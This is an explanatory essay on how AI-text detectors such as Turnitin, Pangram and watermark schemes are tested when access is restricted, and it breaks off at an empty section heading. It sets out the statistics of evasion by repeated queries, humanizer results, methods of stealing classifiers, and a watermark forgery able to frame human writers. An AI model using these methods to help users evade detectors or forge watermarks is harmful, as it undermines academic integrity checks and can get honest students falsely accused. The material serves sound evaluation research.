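# Testing AI-text detectors that cannot be openly released

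## How detectors score text and what it takes to test one

An AI-text detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can produce a passable essay in seconds. Since 2023, many schools and universities have run student work through detectors and used the scores in misconduct cases. One widely used detector comes from Turnitin, whose software universities already relied on to find copied passages.

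A researcher testing Turnitin's detector and a student trying to evade it both need to submit text and see the scores. The researcher submits a few thousand essays of known origin and counts how many human-written ones the detector flags and how many generated ones it misses. The student rewords a generated essay until its score drops. If Turnitin cannot tell the two users apart, giving the researcher access also gives it to the student, but refusing both leaves the company's own error rates as the only ones available.

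In 2023, Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues concluded that no publicly available detector was reliable enough for practical use. The Washington Post's *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That’s a Big Problem For Teachers* reported that Feizi had not tested Turnitin's detector, which only paying institutions could get. A Turnitin spokeswoman replied that its capabilities were "minimally similar" to those in the study. Feizi asked the company to publish its full results and let independent researchers run their own tests. In Drozdowski's *Testing Turnitin’s New AI Detector*, Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, promises transparency up to a point: "we also don't want to give students a roadmap to cheat."

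*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) points out that a detector of synthetic images and video becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it. Essays add a complication, because not everyone who tries out different wordings is an evader (someone who changes AI-written text so that a detector passes it). TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student who spent hours rephrasing sentences that detectors had labelled machine-generated, although every line was original. A company looking at that student's queries (the successive texts submitted for a score) would have trouble telling them from an evader's.

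### Classifiers, predictability tests and watermark readers

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects many human-written and AI-written texts and adjusts a neural network until its output separates the two. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two such products, GPTZero and Pangram. Pangram's developers pair human samples with generated "mirrors" that closely match them, which makes it harder for the network to rely on differences of topic or genre.

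A classifier's performance depends on the data its developer trained it on. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram on 100 human-written scientific abstracts from 2010 and on counterparts written by several language models. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of that model's abstracts as fully human, though nobody had tried to disguise them. It made no mistakes on the human abstracts. Pangram 3.3.2, released in May, performed much better on GPT 5.4, presumably because the company had added that model's output to the training data.

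Predictability tests need no collection of labelled examples. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and text that a model wrote tends to consist of tokens that models find likely. The simplest test runs the passage through a scoring model and averages the log-probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

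A high average points to AI, but plain or formulaic human prose is predictable too, and later methods try to correct for this. Binoculars, an open-source detector, contrasts the probabilities from two different models. *Sem-Detect* (2026) explains that DetectGPT makes small changes to the passage and checks whether its probability falls, since a model's own output tends to be near a local peak in probability. Fast-DetectGPT measures a similar quantity with much less computation. Chechitelli also described Turnitin's tool to Drozdowski in terms of how often a writer uses the most probable next word, but a trained classifier can detect that regularity too, so the description fits either family.

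Watermark readers work differently, because the company running the language model has to cooperate. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) summarises the best-known scheme. At each step, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as "green", and the generator makes green tokens slightly more probable. Whoever holds the key can later count them. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average. If the tokens behave independently, chance would produce a count that high in roughly one in a hundred million unwatermarked passages.

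Bahri and Wieting's own scheme has the generator draw several candidate continuations, score each with the key, and keep the highest. To read the watermark, one combines each short run of tokens in the passage with the key to get a number $R_i$ that looks random to anyone else. The sum of $n$ such numbers has a known distribution $F_n$ when the text carries no watermark, and so the reader can report

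$$p = 1 - F_n(R_1 + \dots + R_n),$$

the probability of a sum at least this high in unwatermarked text. This is a real advantage for testing. The rate of false alarms follows from the mathematics, given the independence assumption, whereas for a classifier somebody has to measure it on human writing. Detection itself is less certain. Bahri and Wieting prove a lower bound on performance that improves with longer text and with more uncertainty in the model's choices. Where the model is nearly sure of the next token, the key has almost nothing to choose between.

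The larger limitation is coverage. A reader can recognise only text from a generator that used its key, and a school rarely knows which model a student used. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) cites tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, who probed several popular model services for known kinds of watermark and found no strong evidence of any. (Their tests may of course have missed some.)

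### From a score to a flag

Detectors of every family give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) describes the trade-off in choosing that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that are flagged, and the detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that are flagged. AI-written texts that are not flagged are misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it either lowers the detection rate too or leaves it unchanged.

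A detector's threshold affects both its detection rate and its false positive rate, so a detection rate quoted without the matching false positive rate is almost meaningless. There are several defensible ways to pick the threshold, which suit different needs. Jabarian and Imas first choose the threshold that maximises the gap between the two rates, which treats a percentage point of false accusations as no worse than a percentage point of misses. A university would probably consider false accusations worse. They then cap the false positive rate, at 0.5% for instance, and measure how much AI text each detector still finds. *SnapJudge* (2026), which concerns mathematical and scientific writing, uses a stricter cap of 0.1%. Under that cap, a version of the classifier EditLens flagged 70.6% of one set of AI-polished passages, while Binoculars flagged 1.5%.

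Turnitin chose to miss some AI writing rather than wrongly flag more human writing. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, says that the company does not report AI writing below 20% of a document and tests to keep false positives under 1%. According to The Washington Post, the rate of under 1% applies to whole documents that the software judges to be more than 20% AI-written. Turnitin gave a false positive rate of 4% for individual sentences, and Chechitelli, also of Turnitin, gave no rate for documents below the 20% threshold.

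Other products return labels with a middle category, and the tester (someone outside the company who measures its error rates) has to decide how to count it. Pangram scores a document segment by segment before giving an overall label, which can be "mixed". GPTZero also labels text as human, mixed or AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI, and counted GPTZero's "mixed" as AI. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Of the 118 disagreements, 108 were articles that Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested detectors on AI text written to imitate particular authors. Pangram missed 10.1% of it, or 6.1% if "mixed" counts as a detection.

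### Why the share of AI-written essays matters

The share of accusations that are false depends on both the detector's false positive rate and how many of the essays are AI-written, so a false positive rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of accusations are false.

Chechitelli told Drozdowski that Turnitin finds about 85% of AI writing and accepts missing about 15% to keep false positives below 1%. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) gives a rough guide to how many essays are AI-written. Between October 2025 and April 2026, 9.8% of British and 10.2% of Australian university submissions scored above 80% AI, compared with 19.4% in the United States. These figures come from the detector itself, so they include its false positives and exclude the AI writing it misses, but one in ten is a reasonable round number.

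If a detector flags 85% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones, then in a set of 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-written, it would flag 850 AI-written essays and 90 human-written ones. About 10% of the 940 flagged essays would therefore be from students who wrote their own work.

If rewording becomes common and the detection rate falls to 20%, the detector still flags 90 human essays but only 200 AI-written ones, so 31% of the flags are wrong. The false positive rate hasn't changed, so no additional honest students are accused, but each accusation is much weaker evidence because the detector catches far fewer AI-written essays. A disciplinary panel that relies on the company's "under 1%" false positive rate would have no way of noticing this change.

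With $b$ for the share of essays that are AI-written, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-b)f}{bd+(1-b)f}.$$

| AI-written essays in 10,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% | 1% | 850 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1% | 200 | 90 | 31% |
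| 500 | 85% | 1% | 425 | 95 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 85% | 1% | 1,700 | 80 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 0.01% | 850 | about 1 | 0.1% |

The row with 500 AI-written essays is close to Turnitin's figures for secondary schools, where 5% to 6% of submissions score above 80%. The same detector is therefore less trustworthy in a school than in an American university, because fewer pupils hand in generated work. The last row uses the standard that Feizi proposed to The Washington Post for detectors used on students. Feizi thought no detector could meet it at the time.

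### Three questions inside "accuracy"

Turnitin has also claimed that its detector is 98% accurate. Drozdowski reports that Chris Mueck, an instructional technologist at Johns Hopkins University, took this to mean "a 1 in 50 chance" that a flagged text is human. In the example above, the chance is about one in ten. That detector still classifies 850 AI-written essays and 8,910 human ones correctly, or 97.6% of all essays, so a claim of 98% accuracy and a 15% miss rate can both be true. Overall accuracy also changes little when rewording helps AI-written essays evade detection. If the detection rate drops to 20%, accuracy falls only to 91.1%, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

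A test is more useful if it separately measures how often a detector flags human text, unaltered AI text, and AI text that someone has changed to evade detection. Good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the others. In the GPT 5.4 episode, the detector made no errors on human abstracts but missed two thirds of the unaltered AI abstracts.

The gap between untouched and altered text can be just as wide. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested detectors on a set of AI-written documents before and after a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection, was applied. Pangram 4 flagged 97.8% of 4,920 untouched documents and 78.5% of 200 humanized ones. EditLens flagged 88.3% of the untouched documents and none of the humanized ones. The Decoder (2026) reports Pangram's own figure for text from 13 common humanizers as 98.83%. The two Pangram figures for humanized text need not contradict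 each other, since "humanized" covers many tools and kinds of document, but a buyer who saw only one would misjudge how settled the matter is.

Many essays also fit neither "human" nor "AI". According to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), about half of the American university work that Turnitin assesses shows at least some AI writing. In *SnapJudge*'s tests, the EditLens classifier flagged 65.1% of passages after major AI polishing and 7.8% after the lightest. That 7.8% is a worrying false positive rate if the school allows students to tidy their grammar with ChatGPT, and a poor detection rate if it doesn't. No test can settle what should be treated as AI writing, so a tester has to define it before counting errors.

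### What each level of access allows

Leibowicz and colleagues rank detectors by how exposed they are, from models that anyone can download to models whose existence is secret. Text detectors can usefully be divided into six levels of access: published weights, unlimited scores, a limited number of scores, yes/no labels, access for institutions only, and no access.

Published weights, the numbers that fix a trained network's behaviour, give a tester everything. The tester can run the detector on a private computer, so that confidential student essays never leave it, try any threshold, and keep the exact version for others to repeat the test. The evader can do all of this too, and can also calculate which changes of wording would lower the score most, or train a rewriting model against the detector. Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that any determined adversary who holds the trained detector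 can hide the traces it looks for. Nor does openness make a detector good. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on Jabarian and Imas's study from the University of Chicago, puts the share of human text that open-source options misclassify at up to 78%, though the study's open-source baseline was a single older model, RoBERTa. (A developer can also publish a detector's design and keep the weights. Evaders must then train their own copy, and testers learn how the product works but not how often it errs.)

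With unlimited scores, the detector stays on the company's servers and anyone may query it as often as they like or can afford. A tester can still plot the full trade-off between false positives and misses, but no longer controls which version is being tested. Epoch AI notes that makers can update detectors without notice, so it ties its results to the versions available in June 2026. Numerical scores also help an evader by showing whether each edit worked.

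Even blind trial and error can beat a detector if the evader has enough queries. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that an adversary can beat a detector that is 99.9% accurate by testing, on average, 1,000 variations of the same item. If each variation has probability $q$ of escaping detection, the expected number of tries is $1/q$, or about seven for a detector that misses 15% of AI text. This calculation treats the variations as independent, which makes evasion look easier than it is, because a detector that flags one version of an essay will probably flag a near-copy. Price does little to deter evaders. The Decoder gives Pangram's rate for automated queries as $0.05 per 100 words, so seven tries on a 500-word essay cost less than $2, while a tester with 10,000 such essays would pay $2,500.

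The main problem with rationed scores, where the company grants each user a fixed number of queries, is that a tester needs far more queries than an evader. An evader has one essay to get through. A tester who wants to check a false positive rate of 1% on 1,000 human essays expects ten false flags, and luck alone could easily make it five or fifteen. Checking Feizi's 0.01% would take around 30,000 human essays without a single false flag. A ration small enough to hinder an evader therefore makes serious testing impossible, unless the company gives known testers a larger one. Leibowicz and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, "goldilocks exposure", in which a few trusted parties get the strongest detectors and a wider circle gets weaker versions, with limits and monitoring. This may suit newsrooms checking videos, but it suits testers less well, because a weaker version has different error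 rates from the one that schools use on students.

If a detector returns only yes/no labels instead of scores, evaders can't see whether an edit brought them closer to passing, but they can still try variations until one passes. Testers can count false positives and misses at the company's chosen threshold, but not at a stricter one. That matters to a university that would accept missing more AI text in exchange for fewer false accusations.

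Turnitin's detector is a familiar example of one available only through institutions, with scores going to staff. Insiders can try it, as Drozdowski did with a handful of texts while teaching at Johns Hopkins, and the company can invite outsiders. A Washington Post columnist tested 16 samples before the launch and found over half of the results at least partly wrong. A researcher without a subscribing university or an invitation has no access. Someone trying to evade the detector needs a helpful insider or a reseller, and Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* describes detection scores on sale in open marketplaces. Most students would need neither, because they could use a humanizer whose maker has already tested it against the detector. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish people who can work out how to defeat a detector from consumers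 who use tools that others have built, and a humanizer's maker needs to get access only once to serve any number of customers. An evader can also practise on an open detector and hope for transfer, meaning that text reworded to pass one detector passes others too.

The most restricted detectors are those that nobody outside the developer can query. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes The Wall Street Journal on a watermarking system that OpenAI had built but not released. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT." OpenAI told Gizmodo that its concerns included circumvention by bad actors and harm to groups such as non-English speakers. Gizmodo also raised the concern that a broad release would let somebody decipher the watermark. Outsiders could do little with the 99.9% figure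 because they didn't know how much text was "enough." Justin Fisher, a Daily Nous reader, objected that it might mean many books' worth, in which case the figure would not show how well the detector worked on a student paper, or on one the student had lightly edited. Only someone with access to the detector could settle the point. Even without feedback from the detector, an evader could have paraphrased the essay, a method that Bahri and Wieting's survey of earlier work lists as effective against both watermarks and other detectors.

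## What theory says about giving access to evaders and testers

Suppose a company allows every user 20 queries. An evader rewords one generated essay 20 times and submits every version, while a tester submits 20 essays that people wrote. The queries help the evader much more, because the evader needs only one version to pass, whereas 20 essays are too few for the tester to estimate precisely how often the detector flags human writing.

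Let $c$ be the probability that the detector flags a rewording. If the answers are independent of one another, the detector flags all $n$ versions with probability $c^n$, so the evader's chance of at least one pass is

$$1-c^n.$$

With $c=0.95$ and $n=20$, this comes to about 0.64. Even if a detector flags 95% of reworded essays, nearly two in three evaders with 20 tries each would get past it.

The best result the tester can hope for is 20 essays and no flags. If the true false positive rate is $f$, that happens with probability $(1-f)^n$. The tester can then reject, with 95% confidence, any value of $f$ that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-f)^n=0.05$ and solving for $f$ gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

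$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 essays that is about 14%. The tester has a perfect result and still can't exclude a detector that falsely flags one honest student in seven. (A single flag among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%.)

| Queries | Evader's chance of at least one pass | Tester's bound on the false positive rate after no flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
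| 50 | 92% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.0% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 1.0% |

Every 13 or 14 extra queries halve an evader's chance of failing, but a tester must double the number of essays to halve the upper bound on the detector's false positive rate. Changing the query limit therefore doesn't help, because a tester needs at least 300 queries to confirm a false positive rate below 1%, and an evader with that many is practically certain to succeed.

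### When the answers are not independent

Rewordings of one essay have a lot in common, so a detector will tend to classify them the same way. Suppose each rewording passes 10% of the time for half of all generated essays and never for the other half. The average pass rate is still 5%, but 20 tries now succeed for 44% of essays instead of 64%. Any variation of this kind between essays lowers the evader's average chance. In the extreme case, where every version of an essay gets the same result, 20 tries have the same 5% chance of success as one.

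The evader can also learn from the answers, which has the opposite effect. If each answer cuts the chance of a flag by one percentage point, from 95% on the first try to 76% on the twentieth, the evader has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Which effect is larger depends on how well evaders can use the feedback, which researchers have measured in experiments.

The tester's essays may not be independent either. Twenty answers to one exam question from one class resemble each other, and if they carry only as much information as five unrelated essays, the bound on the false positive rate rises from 14% to 45%. A tester can avoid this by taking one essay from each of 20 equally large groups of students. If the groups have different false positive rates $f_1,\dots,f_{20}$ with average $\bar f$, the chance of no flags is the product of the terms $(1-f_i)$, which is at most $(1-\bar f)^{20}$.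 The 14% bound therefore still holds for the average, and is slightly cautious. However, one group could still have a very high rate, since only one of its essays was tested.

Feedback helps the tester much less than it helps the evader. The detector's earlier answers might help the tester find kinds of human writing that it handles badly. But if the tester uses those answers to choose essays, the results no longer show how often the detector flags ordinary students.

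### Scores, labels and the number of queries

An evader can tell from scores whether each edit helped, but can rarely tell from labels alone. If replacing one phrase lowers an essay's score from 0.98 to 0.96 and the threshold is 0.5, the label stays "AI". A small edit can change the label only when the score is near the threshold.

Seeing only which messages a filter blocks can still be enough to evade it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who can send messages to a test account and see which ones get through. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and wants a version of the spam that passes with as few changed words as possible. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if the number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (roughly, if it doesn't grow explosively as the number of features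 rises).

Lowd and Meek's method for filters that add up a weight for each word present starts from the message that passes. It changes that message towards the spam step by step, keeping a change only if the result still passes. It also tries replacing two remaining differences with one. The search therefore stays close to the threshold, where labels are informative. When neither kind of change works, the message differs from the spam by at most twice the smallest possible number of words. The spammer never has to work out the filter's weights, which is an advantage because Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given word matters can be computationally intractable.

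They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words to choose from, the median run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With 1,000 randomly chosen words, the medians fell to 23,000 and 9,000. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the cheapest possible. (These figures leave out the 16% to 28% of runs in which the search never found a usable starting point.)

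Rationing may protect a detector less than these numbers suggest, even though no company would give away 9,000 free queries. The numbers count the queries needed to find a nearly optimal disguise, and a student needs only an acceptable one. The student can also ask a language model to reword a whole paragraph fluently, whereas Lowd and Meek's search changed a few words at a time without regard to grammar. Lowd and Meek expected knowledge of the domain to cut the number of queries significantly. However, the student would know less about the detector than their spammer knew about the filter. The spammer could guess that the filter relied on words, but nobody outside a detector company knows exactly which features of an essay a neural network responds to.

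Some classifiers are provably hard to evade efficiently. Lowd and Meek give the example of one that passes only two inputs. A spammer who knows one of them can find the other, better one only by luck or by an exponentially long search. This result offers little protection to a detector for schools, which has to pass nearly everything that students write themselves and so leaves an evader many targets.

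*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to a much wider family of classifiers, those for which either the flagged inputs or the passed ones form a convex region (one without dents or holes). Mapping the whole boundary can take exponentially many queries in the number of features, but finding one input that passes and is close to what the evader wants takes only polynomially many. Nobody has shown that modern text detectors belong to this family. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that a detector is safe as long as outsiders can't reconstruct it.

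The best-known measurement of how much scores help an attacker comes from image recognition. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) altered images slightly so that a classifier would assign them to a category chosen in advance. The median attack took 11,550 queries with access to scores and 2.7 million with labels only, more than 200 times as many. The success rates were 99.2% and 90%, respectively. Scores probably also reduce the number of queries needed to attack an essay detector, but the exact ratio won't carry over, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a word.

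An evader can also use scores to copy the classifier. The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each of $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum to a probability. Undoing the conversion turns each score into a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable queries recover the model exactly. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports that this took 41 queries on average and at most 113. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Current detectors have far more parameters, and recovering them all would take an impractical number of queries, but by Nelson and colleagues' argument, an evader wouldn't need a copy of the detector.

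A company could limit the similarity of queries instead of their number, because an evader submits many versions of one text while a tester submits many different texts. *Blacklight* (2020), a defence for image classifiers, detects attacks by looking for similar queries, since nearly all the queries in these attacks are small variations on one image. It recognised one type of attack after fewer than 40 queries on average. This is the most promising way so far to tell evaders from testers, but it has limits for essays. Twenty tries already give an evader a good chance of success, so detection near the fortieth could come too late. Thorough paraphrases are also less alike than slightly altered images, and an honest student who keeps rephrasing an original essay to escape a false flag would be mistaken for an evader.

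### A limit on every detector

Restricting access can at best preserve whatever accuracy a detector has. There is also a limit on how accurate any detector can be, and it applies whether or not the detector is secret. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, a study that Feizi co-wrote, proved that

$$\text{AUROC}\le \frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

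AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

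TV is the total variation distance between AI-written and human-written text. It is the largest difference in how often the two sources produce texts from any one set. If the set with the largest difference contains 70% of AI-written essays and 20% of human-written ones, TV is 0.5. TV is 0 when the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 when no text could come from both.

The proof is short. The texts that a detector flags at a given threshold are themselves a set, so the detection rate $d$ can exceed the false positive rate $f$ by at most TV:

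$$d\le \min(f+\text{TV},\,1).$$

The area under this line, as $f$ runs from 0 to 1, is the bound on AUROC. For TV = 0.5 it is $0.5+0.5-0.125=0.875$.

A school needs a low false positive rate, and at low rates the bound $d\le f+\text{TV}$ is much more informative than a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.875.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% |
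|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Even at a TV of 0.5, a detector that falsely flags 1% of human-written essays can flag at most about half of the AI-written ones. Flagging 90% at the same false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any distribution of human writing, there is some distribution of machine writing for which a detector reaches the AUROC bound exactly, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the texts.

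The theorem is solid, but whether it makes detection impossible depends on the actual value of TV, which nobody knows for essays. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, and they offer two experiments in support. One used small neural networks trained on artificial sequences of three tokens, where TV can be calculated exactly. The other compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation manageable. In both, larger models came closer to the text they were imitating.

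This is weak evidence about current models. Sorting words into five groups can only hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger than the measured ones. Companies also train chatbots to be helpful and polite, not just to predict human text, and the extra training may make their writing less like students' writing. If Turnitin's own figures are right (85% of AI writing found, with under 1% false positives), TV for the essays it checks must be at least 0.84.

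A poor test result doesn't show that TV is small either. The theorem limits how well the best possible detector can do, and a particular detector may do far worse. Pangram missed two thirds of GPT 5.4's abstracts, but an update soon improved its detection, so the abstracts must already have been distinguishable.

However, an evader can try to make TV smaller. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the theorem covers any two sources, including one student's writing and a model trained to imitate that student. Rewording AI text also creates a new source, which may be closer to human writing. If it is close enough, keeping the detector secret will not make it reliable.

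### More text to judge

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but dispute the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), they object that the result does not account for how many texts are available and how long they are. If a detector can examine $n$ independent samples from the same source, the relevant distance is between whole collections. That distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, unless the two sources are identical.

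If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, you can learn almost nothing from one toss about whether it is fair, but a thousand tosses are usually enough to tell. Similarly, a sentence that is only slightly more typical of a model than of a person is weak evidence that a model wrote the text, but many such sentences together can be strong evidence.

For a target AUROC of $A$, Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed at the order of

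$$\frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A},$$

so halving TV roughly quadruples the amount of text required. A standard inequality gives a more concrete guarantee. The distance between collections of $n$ independent samples is at least $1-(1-\text{TV}^2)^{n/2}$. If TV for a single sentence is 0.1, then 460 independent sentences are enough to raise the distance to 0.9. An essay of 25 sentences is guaranteed only 0.12. (The true figure could be a good deal higher, since this is the worst case.)

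Their experiments show the same trend. The AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two independent passages instead of one. Existing detectors improved from about 50% to 90% as passages grew longer. Paraphrasing lowered one detector's performance by roughly 15%, but longer passages still helped it.

This reply works better for social media accounts, Chakraborty and colleagues' main example, than for schools. An automated account may post thousands of messages, all from the same model. A student hands in one essay of a fixed length, and its sentences aren't independent because they share a topic and an argument. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent text and find that detection then takes more samples.

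The calculation for pooled texts assumes that one source wrote the entire collection. If a university pooled everything a student had submitted over a year, and the student had used ChatGPT for two essays out of ten, that assumption would be false. Even a reliable finding about the whole collection wouldn't show which two essays to investigate.

Neither side's theorem can stand in for a test: a company that wants to claim a particular detection rate still has to demonstrate it.

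### Kerckhoffs's principle

An old principle from cryptography is also an argument against keeping a detector secret. In 1883, the Dutch-born cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can easily change, should have to remain secret. Modern cryptographers follow this principle because designs leak, replacing one is slow and expensive, and flaws are more likely to be found if many experts can study a design.

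This doesn't mean that companies should publish their detectors, because a classifier has nothing that works like a key. Its weights seem the closest equivalent, since a company can keep them private even if it publishes the design. But an opponent can't work out a good cipher's key even by having any number of chosen messages encrypted. An evader can learn useful information about a classifier's weights from its answers, and can succeed without knowing the weights at all.

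Changing a key makes the old one useless, but an essay that passed a detector may well pass the retrained version, which has learned the same task from much of the same data. Lowd and Meek left open whether the knowledge to defeat a classifier today would still be useful after retraining. A secret threshold helps even less, because an evader can see whether an essay passes without knowing the threshold.

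A company could get something closer to a secret key by secretly picking one of several detectors at random for each essay. An evader who had beaten one detector could never be sure of passing. But two students could submit the same text and get different results, which would be hard to defend in a misconduct hearing.

So the principle applies to detectors only in part. It is a good reason not to rely on secrecy for long. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* found that the assumption of a secret model failed for every prediction service it examined. A cautious tester should therefore also measure the detection rate against evaders who know the detector well. The principle is a much weaker argument for publishing the weights, because a cipher's key still protects messages after its design is published, but a classifier has no other protection once its weights are public.

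Secrecy also matters less for the false positive rate, because rewording by evaders doesn't affect it. A company may have a legitimate reason to conceal how its detector works, but that reason doesn't justify withholding evidence about false positives if someone can collect that evidence without giving evaders unlimited queries.

Watermarks do have a key, so Kerckhoffs's principle fits them much better. A company can publish the method and keep the key private, but the key's effects can still leak through the model's text. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times and recorded which words tended to follow each of 181 common words. From this they estimated which words the key favoured, without learning the key itself, and built a tool that helps a person write sentences carrying the watermark. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, meaning it nearly always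 scored the forged human text higher than genuine watermarked text. The attack did not query the detector, so limiting access to the detector would not have prevented it.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

With most watermarks, the same key puts the pattern into the text and reads it, so the company must either run every check itself or share the key. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues object to both options in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2025). Someone who wants to check a medical summary may not want to send it to the company. The company may also have a conflict of interest, so a court that needs to know whether the company's model produced some harmful text can't reasonably rely on the company to say. An earlier version, *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), adds that a checking service costs money to run. Sharing the key would solve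 these problems but create a worse one, because anyone could then put the watermark into text that no model wrote, for example to frame a classmate at school.

The conflict-of-interest argument also applies to companies like Turnitin that report error rates for classifiers they sell.

Fairoze and colleagues' solution is a digital signature, a standard cryptographic tool with two keys. The private key creates signatures and the public key verifies them, and knowing the public key doesn't help anyone create a valid signature. Their method hides a signature in the text as follows:

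1. The model writes a short opening passage as usual.
2. The company's software computes a hash of the passage (a fixed-length string of bits that looks random and changes completely if the passage changes) and signs it with the private key.
3. The model writes the next few characters. The software hashes them and compares the result with the next bits of the signature. If they don't match, the model tries different wording until they do.
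4. This continues until the text contains the whole signature.

Anyone can check a text, without the language model or any secret, by recomputing the hashes, reading off the signature and verifying it with the public key. When the next word is almost certain, as "Rex" is after "Tyrannosaurus", its hash may not match the signature. An error-correcting code adds enough redundancy to recover the signature despite a few such mismatches.

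This is close to ideal for a tester interested in false positives. Independent human writing would be falsely flagged only if it contained a valid signature by chance, which is so unlikely that it would never happen in practice. The guarantee rests on the security of the signature method, which outsiders can examine. A flag would still show only that the passage came from the model, and the student might have quoted it openly.

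This design makes the watermark less robust. In the most compact version that Fairoze and colleagues tested, one signature took up about 1,000 tokens, or very roughly 750 words, so a 500-word essay would be too short to hold one. Each hash also depends on the text before it, so an edit near the beginning of a signature scrambles most of what follows. The error-correcting code can repair far fewer mismatches than such an edit causes. Detection is certain only if a long enough stretch survives word for word, and Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that an unrestricted adversary can easily remove the watermark.

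They defend this partly by citing a proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong robustness, in which a watermark survives any rewriting that preserves quality, is impossible in general. That proof also covers watermarks with secret keys, so public checking isn't the only cause of the weakness. A weaker form of robustness may be achievable. Fairoze and colleagues mention a public scheme by Golowich and Moitra that tolerates a certain number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, though they suggest that it still needs to become more practical.

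Public checking also lets evaders test their text as often as they like. That hardly matters with a watermark this fragile, because an evader can change a word in every sentence and be fairly confident, without checking, that the watermark won't be detected. A school that adopted such a watermark would have very little reason to worry about false flags, but it would mainly catch students who pasted in long passages unchanged, and only if they had used a model that adds the watermark.

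## Experiments on rewording text against a detector

An evader can reword a generated essay without consulting any detector, by using a detector that anyone can download, or by repeatedly querying the detector that will judge the essay. Restricting access to a detector prevents only the last method. Comparing experiments that assume different kinds of access therefore gives an idea of how much protection a company gains by keeping its detector closed. Unless stated otherwise, the detection rates below are for a threshold at which the detector flags 1% of human-written texts.

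### Rewording without feedback

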